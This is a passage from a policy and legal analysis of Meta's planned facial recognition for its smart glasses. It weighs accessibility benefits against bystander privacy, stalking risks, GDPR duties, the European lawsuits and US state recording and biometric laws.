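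Meta has discussed all three. In Semafor's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the generative AI craze*, a 2023 interview, Bosworth suggested agreed enrolment, in which a wearer could ask, "do you mind if I just remember your face?" The New York Times reported the other two as options in February 2026. According to Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses*, the glasses might recognise people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, or strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. The Independent's *Meta’s plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses* noted that, according to the Times's sources, wearers would not be able to look up everyone they met.

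The version Bosworth described in July 2026 sounds like agreed enrolment but is really a known-people design, since the wearer could store David's face without asking him. The question from 2023 has disappeared. (A few sentences in an interview are not a specification, so Meta could still bring it back.)

"Opt-in" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the wearer switches the feature on, or that David agrees to be included in it. When WIRED asked in June whether NameTag would be opt-in, Meta declined to answer. Even if Meta had said yes, bystanders would have learned little unless it also said who was opting in.

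### Who would benefit

According to Social Media Today, Bosworth said that the blind community's top request to Meta is to know "who's in the room with me". A sighted person who walks into a meeting can quickly see who is there, but a blind person has to ask or wait for people to speak, and may never learn about someone who stays quiet.

A veterans' group that works with people who have traumatic brain injuries made a similar request, according to Bosworth. Its members wanted to know how they knew the person in front of them and what history they shared. To tell them that, the glasses would need notes on earlier meetings as well as a name, so this use leads towards the kind of continuous memory that Meta is reportedly testing.

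In 2023 Bosworth also mentioned prosopagnosia, or face blindness. People with this condition can see a face clearly but cannot tell whose it is. They often rely on voices, hair or clothes instead, so they may not recognise a colleague who has had a haircut.

Glasses that recognise faces could also help people who forget names. Schneier (2023), in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition*, quotes an article about a prototype that a Facebook engineer had worn on his head about six years earlier. It could have told the wearer a colleague's name, or reminded them at a party to ask about an acquaintance's children. Bosworth calls this "the cocktail party problem". The benefit each time is small, since the wearer could just ask, but a great many people would have it.

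Agreed enrolment would give blind wearers most of what they want, because their friends, relatives and close colleagues would probably say yes. The known-people design is clearly more useful for wearers with memory loss or face blindness. A man with a brain injury may forget to ask for permission, and he most needs help recognising people he met once and has lost track of. Someone with face blindness who works in an office of 300 people would have to explain the condition to each colleague and ask them to enrol.

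Public profiles would add very little to the accessibility case. Sighted people don't know the names of strangers on a train, so blind people don't need those names to be on an equal footing. Bosworth similarly said that blind people were asking about people they know, not asking for a global database.

### What blind wearers and disability advocates say

Blind wearers have complained that Meta's privacy limits go too far. Perez (2024), in *Big flaw with Meta AI and the glasses*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, described taking a picture in a mirror and asking the assistant for the colour of the shirt, which it refused to give. Perez called this "a crippling attention to privacy". The criticism seems fair, since Perez was the only person in the picture.

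But Perez wanted a description, and a system can describe someone without knowing who they are. Lachi, who reviewed the glasses for Consumer Reports, found that they could describe people's clothing, hair colour and facial hair. CBS News reported that they can also read menus aloud and connect a blind wearer to a sighted volunteer through the app Be My Eyes. None of this requires a faceprint. A volunteer could tell the wearer that a tall man in a green jacket had come in, but not that the man was the wearer's brother.

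Support for the glasses is weak evidence of support for facial recognition. The American Bazaar reports that Jonathan Mosen, an executive director at the National Federation of the Blind, wants Meta to keep investing in the glasses because they have helped him a great deal, but his reported remarks do not mention recognising faces. The claim that facial recognition is the top request comes from Bosworth, whose company would sell the feature. The claim is still plausible, because blind people already use other apps that recognise faces. Microsoft's free phone app Seeing AI, for example, has let blind users save friends' faces since 2017.

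*For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) makes the most direct objection from within disability advocacy. Aboulafia, who leads work on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, accuses Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse". The evidence includes the memo that proposed launching the feature at a conference for the blind. Aboulafia also argues that Meta would burden the group it says it wants to help. Blind bystanders cannot see the recording light, and disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and violence from a partner.

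Meta's motive matters less than Aboulafia suggests, because a company can exploit blind people in its publicity and still build something they need. The stronger part of the objection is that disabled people are bystanders too, so the glasses may harm them as well as help them. Errors could also harm a blind wearer more. If the glasses wrongly announce "Anna", a sighted wearer can see that it isn't her, while a blind wearer might start telling a stranger about a hospital appointment.

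Meta could offer recognition only to people with a relevant disability, which would greatly reduce the number of bystanders it affects. One drawback is that wearers would have to prove a disability to a technology company. Kelley, writing for the American Foundation for the Blind, points out that Meta's glasses are cheaper than glasses designed for people with low vision because Meta made them for social media users. The restriction need not raise that price, since Meta could keep selling the same hardware to everyone and limit only the recognition function.

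### The end of anonymity among strangers

On April 13, 2026, 75 organisations asked Meta to abandon facial recognition on all its wearable devices. They included the EFF and groups working against domestic violence. The letter, which ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published, covers everything from clinics to oil executives, but its main argument has five premises:

1. People in public show their faces but not their names, so most of those who see them cannot connect what they see to a particular person's life.
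2. People rely on this when they go to a protest, a clinic or a support group.
3. Glasses that recognise faces would remove this protection without the person noticing.
4. A name leads to much more, such as an address, an employer and a marital status.
5. Wearers cannot get meaningful consent from everyone they pass.

The letter concludes that Meta should not release the feature in any form. The ACLU lawyer Cody Venzke summarised the objection as "Your glasses should not know my name," according to ACLU of Massachusetts.

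People manage in villages where everybody knows everybody, which someone might raise against the second premise, but there the knowledge is mutual. A woman who sees her neighbour leave the clinic may hesitate to gossip because he knows her too and could gossip back. A wearer who reads a stranger's name reveals nothing in return. Villagers also know which neighbours might see them, whereas a patient in a city cannot tell which passer-by has the glasses.

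The fourth premise is often true, at least in the United States, where public records and people-search sites already connect names to addresses. The fifth has support from regulators too. A compendium of the G7 privacy authorities' positions, published by CNIL, says it can be "practically impossible" to get consent from bystanders in the background of a recording.

The third premise depends on the design. *Mark Zuckerberg has a dystopian vision for a surveillance society* (Crockford, 2026) describes a woman on a bus who turns down a man who has asked her out. He then calls her by name and recites her home address and workplace. In the essay's two other scenes, on a street and at a child's birthday party, the person with the information is a stranger to the victim. All three scenes require a design that uses public profiles, and the other two designs would not have given the man on the bus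 any information about the woman.

The same goes for most of the letter's political examples. An opponent of abortion who stands outside a clinic wants the names of strangers, and few patients would enrol with him. The letter also cites a report of an American border agent wearing Meta's glasses on an immigration raid. An agent would get almost nothing from glasses that recognised only people who had agreed to enrol, but could use public profiles to identify protesters. The argument against using public profiles for recognition is therefore very strong. Clear labelling and a perfect recording light would not weaken it, because a patient who knew about the glasses would still have to walk past them to reach the clinic.

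The harm from the known-people design is narrower and easier to miss. A teacher at a meeting for recovering alcoholics might be seen by a former pupil's father, whose friend request she accepted eight years ago. He would probably not recognise her unaided, but the glasses give him her name. The feature has worked as intended, by identifying someone he had forgotten. Whether this counts as help or exposure depends on whether she wanted him to remember her, which the glasses cannot detect. That is the best reason to require her agreement.

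### Stalkers who already know their victims

Campaigners often describe the danger as coming from strangers. UltraViolet, an American women's group, says NameTag could let wearers identify strangers in real time, making it easier to track and stalk them. Refuge, a British domestic-abuse charity, works mainly with people whose abusers are or were close to them. These cases create a different problem for Meta.

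Emma Pickering, who leads Refuge's team on technology-facilitated abuse, told The Independent that instant identification could help abusers locate and track survivors. The team received 829 referrals in 2025, up from 512 in 2024, though part of the increase could reflect greater awareness of the service. The figures cover all kinds of technology, so they do not show how often abusers use glasses, but Refuge says it is seeing more cases of abusers secretly recording survivors with them.

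Bosworth's rule that the wearer must have met the person would exclude the man on Crockford's bus. It would not stop an abusive man's glasses from naming his former wife, because he has met her in person many times.

A man looking for a woman whose face he already knows would have no use for her name, but an alert that she was in view would help him. In a crowded station he can watch only one part of the hall, and he might overlook her if she had dyed her hair. Software could check every face the camera captured clearly. If the glasses also sensed continuously and recorded the time and place of each match, he could discover that she passes a certain corner on Thursdays, even if he had never noticed her there.

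Refuge describes a survivor it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into the linked cloud accounts and found the emergency accommodation where she was staying. The case involved no facial recognition, but if a survivor's own glasses backed up a history of whom they had recognised and where, an abuser with her password could use it to find her too.

Agreed enrolment protects the former wife better than the other designs, provided that she can change her mind. She may have agreed while they lived together, perhaps because refusing would have started an argument. If only he can delete her faceprint, withdrawing her consent has no effect unless he cooperates. A safer system would let her use her own phone to withdraw without telling him, or would make every enrolment expire after a few months unless renewed.

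In a letter of March 17, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Meta how it would obtain "affirmative express consent" and whether people whose images the glasses capture could have their biometric data deleted. For a survivor, the second question is at least as important as the first.

### Whether processing on the phone is enough

Meta usually replies that the data would be encrypted on the wearer's own device, with no central database. This would protect people from some dangers. A hacker could not steal everyone's faceprints from one place, and if Meta truly had no access, neither its employees nor its advertising systems could use them.

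Those measures protect people from Meta but not from the wearer, who holds the phone and sees the name. A local reference set would work just as well for the former husband, and probably faster.

Processing on the phone does not rule out using public profiles either. At the faceprint size found in Meta's app, 200,000 faceprints, enough for a medium-sized city, would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Meta could send each wearer the set for the place they were visiting. The product would work poorly, because at a false-match rate of one in a million comparisons, the glasses would give about 18% of strangers outside the set somebody else's name. Nobody has reported that Meta plans this.

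Protecting bystanders requires a limit on whose faces may be added to the reference set, wherever it is stored, and Meta has not committed to one. According to The Next Web, Meta declined before the June report to answer ten questions from WIRED, including whether it had already created the database of face profiles that NameTag would use.

### Why an opt-in system still scans everyone

Even if Meta limited recognition to people who had agreed to enrol, and implemented this well, the glasses would still have to scan people who had not. Suppose a wearer gets on a train with 30 people in view, and only one of them, Sam, has enrolled. To identify Sam, the software has to compute a faceprint for each face and compare it with the reference set, including the 29 faces it should ignore. In the earlier example of a wearer who sees 500 people at work, 20 of them in the reference set, 96% of the people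 scanned would never have enrolled.

An opt-out list would not solve this and could make it worse. The glasses would have to recognise a woman who objects in order to avoid naming her, so she would need to give Meta a faceprint. Meta would then have to send her faceprint to every wearer's phone, or send every wearer's scans to a server. A leak would be most dangerous for people hiding from someone, who would also have the most reason to join the list.

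Deleting the faceprints of unenrolled people immediately would do much to protect them. The wearer could not collect strangers' faces and name them later, as the software found in Meta's app might have allowed. There would also be no stored faceprints of these people for a thief to steal, for a court to order Meta or the wearer to hand over, or for a later update to search. The G7 compendium repeats an older European recommendation to delete raw sensor data once software has extracted what it needs. That would not be enough for faces, because the sensitive part is the faceprint that the software extracts.

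The 29 passengers would still not have agreed to the scan, however short. One of them might trigger a false match, and the wearer would see a wrong name before the software deleted anything. The passengers also could not check that the software had deleted their scans. A patient outside a clinic who sees a pair of Meta glasses cannot tell which design is running, so she may stay away even if the glasses would not have identified her.

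Defenders and opponents disagree about how much the scan itself matters. A defender can reasonably say that passengers have lost nothing if the measurements of their faces exist for a tenth of a second and nobody can read them. An opponent can answer that people should control whether a machine measures their faces at all, just as a stranger should not take someone's fingerprints on the train, even if they promise to burn the card. Anyone who accepts the opponent's principle also has to reject glasses that recognise only people who agreed to be enrolled, because those glasses still scan everyone else's face to check for a match.

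For those who care mainly about consequences, it looks defensible for the glasses to recognise only people who have agreed to be enrolled and to delete everyone else's face data immediately, at least when the wearer is blind or has memory loss. The harm to each unenrolled passenger would be very small, provided the deletion still worked after every update, which an outside researcher would have to keep testing. The letter's claim that no design change could resolve its concerns is too strong as a claim about harm, but it makes sense as a judgement that Meta has not earned that much trust.

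Meta could also scan far fewer faces by having the glasses look for them only when the wearer asks who is there. Ten questions a day, with six people in view each time, would mean 60 scans. A camera that took a photo every five seconds for 14 hours would make 10,080 scans, even with an average of only one face per photo.

For some purposes the glasses may not need to recognise faces. Friends could agree to have their phones identify them over a short-range radio signal, so the glasses could tell a blind wearer that Sam and Priya were in the room without scanning anyone. The signal would not show which person was Sam, and it would fail if Sam had left the phone elsewhere, but it would still answer the question that Bosworth says blind people ask most.

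### The argument that others will build it anyway

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that Ray-Ban Meta glasses could already be used to identify strangers. Their system, I-XRAY, streamed images from the glasses and searched for the faces with PimEyes, a website that finds other photos of a face online. The system then returned names, addresses and telephone numbers from public sources, according to Biometric Update.

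One of the people they identified was Kashif Hoda, who was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man said he recognised him. The doors closed before Hoda could ask how. He found out a month later from a viral video, as WBUR's *Dox Glasses* recounts.

Meta replied, correctly, that the same software would work with almost any camera. Removing NameTag therefore does not make it impossible to recognise people from their public profiles. Critics answered that glasses are far less conspicuous than a raised phone.

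The components are also for sale, so the premise that others can build glasses that recognise faces is sound. Meta reportedly licensed its facial-recognition software from Rank One Computing, a supplier to the US Marshals Service, and other makers could presumably buy something similar.

Meta's choice could still make a difference. Two capable students had to connect several services to make I-XRAY work, while an update from Meta could add recognition to millions of pairs overnight. People who would never build such a system might well use one already in their glasses. Meta has also held back for years before. Huang and Perloff reported in The Information that Facebook's executives considered a feature for their first glasses in 2021 that would name people at parties, but dropped the idea, partly over privacy. Five years later, Meta still had not released it.

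Meta has hinted that it would not be the first. In February its spokesperson told The Independent that "some products already exist in the market", without naming any. The remark is hard to assess without knowing whom those products can identify. An app that lets a blind person save friends' faces is a precedent for a similar aid on Meta's glasses, but not for glasses that can name anyone with an Instagram account.

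The market is getting more crowded. Aboulafia noted that Snap launched smart glasses in the summer of 2026 and that Google has announced its first pair since Google Glass. In 2013 Google refused to approve facial-recognition apps for Glass. Its new glasses may have a different policy, but the refusal shows that a manufacturer can keep such apps out of its own store. That would not have stopped I-XRAY, which used the glasses only as a camera and did the recognition elsewhere.

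## Who must answer for bystanders' data under European law

So far, Meta has largely decided for itself when the recording light turns on and whether the glasses recognise faces. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits that freedom. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a stranger's face in the background of a photo. Most of its duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. A controller must have a legal basis for using the data, tell people about that use, and respond when they ask for a copy or ask to have the data deleted.

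According to a statement the EDPB adopted on October 13, 2026, the controller of data from smart glasses may be the wearer, the company that makes the glasses, or the provider of a connected app or AI service. Two or more of them can be joint controllers if they make decisions about the data together. The controller can change from one use of the camera to the next.

The statement is not binding. The EDPB (2026) announced it as an "initial statement" offering "preliminary guidance", and it names no manufacturer, as Rijo noted in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* (2026). But the board's members are the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, so the statement indicates how they would probably argue a case. Ireland's authority takes the lead on Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin.

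### Where the exemption for private life ends

The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. Without this exemption, people would need a legal basis for every picture in a family album. According to the EDPB, the exemption covers a wearer who shares a photo only with a relative or friend, or who uses the glasses to translate a private conversation. It does not cover a wearer who posts the photo on a public account or uses the glasses for work or politics.

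The EDPB reads the exemption narrowly and cites three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2003, the court denied the exemption to a Swedish parish worker who had written about colleagues on a web page. In 2019, it did the same to a Latvian man who had filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube. In 2014, it denied the exemption to a Czech homeowner who had published nothing, because his security camera also covered the street, which is a public space.

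The Czech ruling does not settle whether wearers are exempt if they film strangers in the street and show nobody the footage. Luxembourg's data-protection authority thinks the GDPR probably applies once a wearer films passers-by in public, and that the wearer could then find it very hard to show a legal basis. Hamburg's authority takes a similar view. According to Krempl's *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (2026), it says wearers also lose the exemption if they let Meta train AI on their data.

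This stricter reading is hard to confine to glasses, because a tourist who filmed a crowded square on a phone would also become a controller, with a duty to inform everyone in it. A court could follow the Czech ruling and still exempt the tourist, because a camera that films one pavement day and night reveals when the neighbours come and go, unlike a 20-second clip. A wearer whose glasses took photos all day would find it harder to rely on that distinction.

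### Three ordinary uses

Suppose the wearer at the birthday party sends the picture of the cake to a sister who could not come, and two guests are in it. The wearer is exempt and owes the guests nothing under the GDPR, but the exemption does not cover companies that supply the means. If the picture goes through WhatsApp, Meta must answer for whatever it decides to do with data about the guests. National law may give the guests further rights. In Luxembourg, for example, people can sue over a picture that infringes their right to their own image, whether or not the GDPR applies.

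The man who filmed a woman at the tram stop became a controller by posting the clip on a public account. He needs a legal basis for showing her, and she can demand that he delete the clip. The Dutch data-protection authority, the AP, says wearers may share images only if everyone in them has given permission, according to DutchNews.nl's *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (2026). The GDPR makes allowances for journalism, but a joke about a stranger's coat is unlikely to qualify. Her main difficulty is that she may not know who he is.

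The third wearer asks Meta AI what the flowers in a vase are while a guest is standing behind them. The EDPB gives almost this example. A provider that answers the wearer by analysing a camera image with other people in it can be a controller even if the wearer is exempt. Meta would then need a legal basis for processing the guest's image and would have to inform the guest, but on newer models the recording light stays off when the assistant uses the camera. Meta's current design conflicts most clearly with the EDPB's statement on this point.

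### Duties that Meta cannot pass to wearers

The statement's central point is that makers and AI providers "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties. Meta has said that wearers are responsible for using the glasses safely. Poland's data-protection authority, UODO, also reminds wearers that they are legally responsible if they unlawfully collect or share other people's data. Wearers can have duties, but Meta has its own. For example, a wearer who announces "I'm filming" hasn't told people what Meta may do with the video.

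Meta has no obvious way to contact a stranger on the pavement. The EDPB therefore doubts that privacy notices are enough, as SmarterArticles reported, and suggests signals from the glasses themselves:

- lights that people can see in many lighting conditions
- sounds such as a shutter click, or commands that the wearer has to speak aloud
- frames that are easier to tell apart from ordinary glasses
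- alerts on the phones of people who have opted in

It also says that these signals should be hard or impossible to disable, and that the glasses should not record when the wearer has covered the indicator. Meta's tamper check has the same purpose, although some stickers got past it in July. A phone alert might have reached the woman at the tram stop while she read the timetable, but it might not have told her who was filming.

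Even a perfect recording signal would not provide a legal basis for using bystanders' data. The EDPB considers valid consent from bystanders difficult to obtain, and consent given after the recording does not count. Meta would probably have to rely on legitimate interest, which lets a controller use data without consent if its aim is lawful, the data is necessary for that aim, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Using the glasses to identify flowers might meet these conditions.

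Legitimate interest is much less likely to justify training AI on the same picture. The EDPB says it would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training that bystanders would not expect. The board does not rule it out, and it links the difficulty to "the current insufficient transparency", so a company that found a better way to inform bystanders would have a stronger case.

### What deleting the footage would change

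Under the reported plan for super-sensing, Meta would delete the photos and sound and keep what the software extracted from them, but the GDPR would still apply. The statement lists capturing and collecting as forms of processing, alongside storing, so photographing an identifiable person counts even if the software deletes the photo a second later. Bitkom, the German industry association, distinguishes between recording, processing and storage in its guide and argues that sensing is not automatically recording. That distinction may matter under a law against covert recording, but the GDPR covers all three.

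Deletion would still help Meta, because the GDPR requires controllers to keep no more data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. But the law would continue to protect any personal data in the text the software wrote. A note that a named colleague has a job offer, for example, is personal data about her, and she could ask for a copy or a correction. A note such as "Children playing near the swings" identifies nobody, so the GDPR would probably no longer apply once the photo is gone.

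Leaving the light off would weaken Meta's legal case. The test for legitimate interest depends partly on what people expect, and few would expect a friend's glasses to photograph them every few seconds. Meta would also have to show that it needed so much data. That would be difficult if the purpose were finding lost keys, which a much narrower system could do, and easier if it were helping someone remember conversations.

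If a version kept all data on the wearer's phone and never sent it to Meta, the company could argue that it was no more a controller than a maker of ordinary cameras. If that argument succeeded and the wearer was also exempt, nobody would have any obligations to the bystander under the GDPR.

Meta could be responsible for bystanders' data even without access to it. In 2018, the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data because the operator influenced the purposes and means of the processing, even though it received only anonymous statistics. Meta would choose how often the glasses took photos and what the software extracted, so it has a good chance of being at least a joint controller. But the EDPB says only that a producer "may be" one, and a court could decide otherwise.

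### Faceprints and the people who never enrolled

The GDPR gives biometric data special protection. It prohibits using a faceprint to identify someone unless an exception applies, as the Luxembourg authority points out. The most relevant exception is explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so Meta could not justify NameTag by arguing that its benefits outweighed a small intrusion.

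This is a problem for even the most careful design, in which the glasses name only people who have agreed. Sam, the one enrolled passenger on the train, can consent to a scan, but the software also has to check the faces of the 29 other passengers, who have not consented.

The EDPB addressed nearly the same situation in its 2020 guidelines on video devices, which the new statement cites for another point. In one example, a hotel uses facial recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but under the guidelines the system is unlawful unless every other guest it scans has agreed too. Deleting the other guests' faceprints immediately would not make the system lawful, because it has already used them for a comparison.

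If the GDPR applies to the glasses in the same way, a system that recognised only people who had agreed to enrol would still be unlawful on a train, however little it harmed the other passengers. The phone-only design would be Meta's best way to avoid this problem. Bosworth's promise that data would be "encrypted locally" does little to protect people from the wearer, but in Europe it could affect whether Meta is a controller. A short-range radio signal between friends' phones would avoid the biometric problem because it would not require faceprints.

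For now, this question concerns a possible product. According to Rijo, Hamburg's investigators found tables for faces in the Meta AI app's database, but the tables were empty.

### Lawsuits, complaints and official advice

Soares lists several actions against the glasses in Europe. The table shows the main ones as they stood in early December 2026.

| Who acted | What they want | State |
|---|---|---|
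| Three Dutch groups, against Meta and EssilorLuxottica | A halt to sales, changes to existing glasses and a bar on AI training with recordings | Hearing on November 26; ruling expected by December 24 |
| German consumer federation vzbv, against Ray-Ban | Accountability for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law | Lawsuit announced on November 24 |
| vzbv, against Meta | Action over allegedly misleading advertising | Proceedings started |
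| HateAid, against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and retailers | Prosecution, and a German sales ban on one model | Complaint filed in August; preliminary review by prosecutors |
| Hamburg's state parliament | A ban on public transport and in swimming pools | Motion adopted on September 2; it calls for a ban but does not impose one |

The Dutch case could produce the first result. The claimants are the consumer association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall. In October, the foundations argued that the glasses breach Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent, as Darroch reported in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (2026). All three now want sales to stop for as long as wearers can film covertly, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026). They are using a summary procedure, in which a judge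 gives a quick, provisional ruling, so a full case could still follow.

IT之家's *因隐私问题，荷兰多个组织要求法院叫停Meta智能眼镜销售* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says the claimants want each defendant that disobeys a court order to pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €100 million. The daily penalty is roughly the price of 300 of the cheapest pairs. If Dutch buyers accounted for 1% of the seven million pairs sold worldwide in 2025, they bought about 190 a day, so ignoring the order would probably cost Meta more than it earned from Dutch sales.

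Meta's lawyer, Bastiaan Kemp, told the court that manufacturers should not have to answer for every deliberate misuse of a product, and that the light shows bystanders when the glasses are recording. He said the demands would amount to a forced recall, hurt ordinary users and leave similar devices on sale. Meta also argued that politicians or the regulator should decide on a ban. EssilorLuxottica said it does not process the videos or have access to them.

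Kemp's point about misuse is strong where a wearer has hidden the light with a sticker, but weaker where the light works and nobody notices it. It also does not cover what Meta itself does with images. Kemp denied that Meta processes footage from the glasses in Europe or unlawfully trains AI on it. The first denial is hard to reconcile with Meta's explanation that the glasses send a photo to its cloud when a wearer asks about their surroundings. Kemp may have meant something narrower than the Chinese summary suggests. If he meant only that the servers are outside Europe, their location would not exempt the processing from the GDPR.

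The claimants have also overstated their case. The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta* says Meta immediately uploads the images and sound to its cloud, but Meta says it receives an ordinary photo only if the wearer shares it or uses certain features.

On November 19, after examining six models, the AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now and urged venue owners to forbid them in their house rules. But it also said that an outright ban is not the solution, and the Dutch cabinet had said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban. This somewhat helps Meta's argument that judges should leave the decision to others, because those others have considered a ban and decided against it. In October, before the AP's advice, the optician chain Hans Anders withdrew the Ray-Ban Meta from its shops in the Netherlands and Belgium.

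In Germany, vzbv's case against Ray-Ban depends heavily on how far the household exemption extends. Hamburg's authority sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use of the glasses in public unless Meta improves their design and default settings. If the authority is right, shops are selling a camera that buyers can rarely use lawfully outside their homes, and the shops should surely tell them so. The lack of a warning matters less if private clips filmed in the street are usually exempt.

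HateAid goes further and argues that selling the glasses is itself a crime. It filed its complaint with prosecutors in Frankfurt, Eunews reports. German law bans devices disguised as everyday objects if they are especially suited to, and intended for, secretly filming or listening to people. In 2017, the Bundesnetzagentur used an earlier version of this rule against a talking doll with a hidden microphone. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, has argued that Germany could ban smart glasses completely. It traces the reasoning to the country's experience with the Stasi, the East German secret police.

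HateAid's difficulty is showing that the glasses are "intended" for covert filming. They are well suited to it, but Meta can point to the light as evidence that it did not intend them for that purpose. The Bundesnetzagentur's favourable inspection of the light supports Meta, while Hamburg's critical one supports HateAid. Their disagreement is another reason the Bundesnetzagentur should publish its test records.

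### The proposed changes to the GDPR

Regulators warn that AI training on bystanders' images would be hard to justify, but EU governments want to make AI training easier. In October, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amendments to the GDPR. Soares reported that the changes would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. The Council also removed an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed.

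Today, people can object to AI training under Article 21 of the GDPR only for reasons to do with their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The Commission's version would have let people refuse without giving a reason, in return for making training easier to justify. The Council's version would also give companies a firmer legal basis for training, but would keep the current rule on objections.

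Sardeli, the noyb lawyer, told Soares that the Council's text would let companies continue training "without obstacles". That may overstate its effect, because recognising that AI training can be a legitimate interest does not mean that it always outweighs the interests of the people in the images. If the final law keeps that balancing test, the EDPB's objection about unsuspecting bystanders would still have some force. The European Parliament must also agree to the text before it becomes law.

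Neither version would help people much if they do not know they have been filmed. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove" that a company has trained AI on someone's data. Even if a woman knew and objected, Meta would have to find her in a large collection of footage before it could remove her, and the obvious way to find her is to compute her faceprint.

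### Redesign or a ban on sales

The governments of Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want the EU to take a common position on smart glasses. They cited facial recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of gender-based violence. At a meeting of ministers around the start of December, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the glasses' benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU law. She nevertheless expressed confidence in the existing rules.

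That confidence is reasonable about the text of the law, since the GDPR already covers most of what the glasses do, but less so about enforcement. Dutch consumers are told it is better not to buy the glasses, while Polish consumers are mainly told how to use them considerately. The CNIL issued its own warning in June and, according to its action plan, has taken the issue to the EDPB. In October, the European consumer organisation BEUC asked the EU to assess the risks and strengthen the safeguards in *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*. With a common position, Meta would at least know which standard its next model has to meet.

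Those who favour redesign argue that a ban would be easy to get around. Jakub Zientala, who runs a public-affairs consultancy, pointed out in Carey's *Do Smart Glasses Need Tougher Privacy Safeguards?* (2026) that people could order the glasses from abroad or bring them home from a trip. This is a better argument against a ban in one country than against one across the EU. Even a ban that some people evaded would reduce the number of wearers, because many people who would buy the glasses in a shopping centre would not import them. A ban would not affect pairs already in use, which is why the Dutch claimants also want those pairs changed.

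Zientala suggests making wearers hold down a button while filming. A hand held to the temple would be visible in bright sun, and bystanders would not need to know what a blinking light means. But the requirement would take away hands-free video, one of the main reasons to buy the glasses, and exclude people who cannot hold down a button. Someone would also presumably sell a clip that holds the button down.

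Consumentenbond has called for a European ban on the glasses "in their current form", according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* (2026). That wording leaves room for a redesigned model, so the two camps are closer than the word "ban" suggests. They still disagree about whether Meta may keep selling the current model in the meantime, and about how well a new one must prevent covert filming. If the Amsterdam court required Meta to make covert filming impossible, no camera glasses could comply, since the owner can always find a way to hide a signal. Meta could comply if the court instead adopted the EDPB's standard, which requires only that signals be difficult to disable given the state of the art.

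## United States law and bans in particular places

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so a bystander's rights depend on the state they are in and on whether the glasses take their picture, record their words or capture their faceprint. No federal rule requires a recording light, according to Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights*, so a manufacturer could drop the light from its next model.

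Filming people in public is mostly lawful in every state. People have little legal claim to privacy in what any passer-by can see, and the First Amendment protects much photography. The main exceptions are places such as bathrooms and changing rooms.

The law is stricter about recording sound than about recording images. Federal law allows someone to record a private conversation if one person in it consents, and that person can be the one recording. About a dozen states, including California and Illinois, require everyone's consent. Only a few states, chiefly Illinois, Texas and Washington, have laws written specifically for biometric data.

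### One café conversation in three states

Suppose a wearer's glasses sense continuously and recognise faces, which no Meta glasses on sale do. In a café, a colleague quietly tells the wearer about a job offer, while a couple at the next table discuss their divorce. With the recording light off, the glasses photograph all three people every few seconds, turn their speech into text, compute their faceprints, and delete the photos and sound.

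| What the glasses do | Illinois | California | A state with neither kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the three people | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Turn the colleague's words into text | Everyone must consent if the conversation is private and the wearer acts secretly | Everyone must consent if the conversation is confidential | The wearer's own consent is enough |
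| Turn the couple's words into text | The couple must consent, on the same conditions | The couple must consent, on the same condition | Federal law forbids it if the couple could reasonably expect that no device would pick them up |
| Compute faceprints | Written consent first; people can sue | Large companies must give notice and honour deletion requests, but need no consent first | No specific rule |

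Deleting the audio would probably not protect the wearer from liability. The federal wiretap law covers using a device to acquire the contents of a conversation, even if no one keeps the audio, and California's law covers eavesdropping with a device as well as recording.

A better defence is that the conversation took place in a café. In California, a conversation is not confidential if the people in it may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The couple know that people at the next table can hear them. They might argue that they expected a stranger to overhear a few words, not a device to transcribe everything, and a court could side with either party. If the couple won, they would receive $5,000 or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, for each violation.

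The wearer's intention matters too, because these laws generally punish deliberate recording. In October 2026, owners complained online that their glasses had recorded conversations without their consent after a software update. Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). A wearer whose glasses record by mistake has probably broken none of these laws, although the people recorded lose as much privacy as they would if the recording were deliberate.

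EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the glasses were already causing "likely unlawful" privacy harms through covert recording. This claim is plausible for recordings of private conversations in California, but too broad if it includes silent photos taken on a street.

### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, a company must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The act does not cover ordinary photographs, but courts have applied it to faceprints computed from them.

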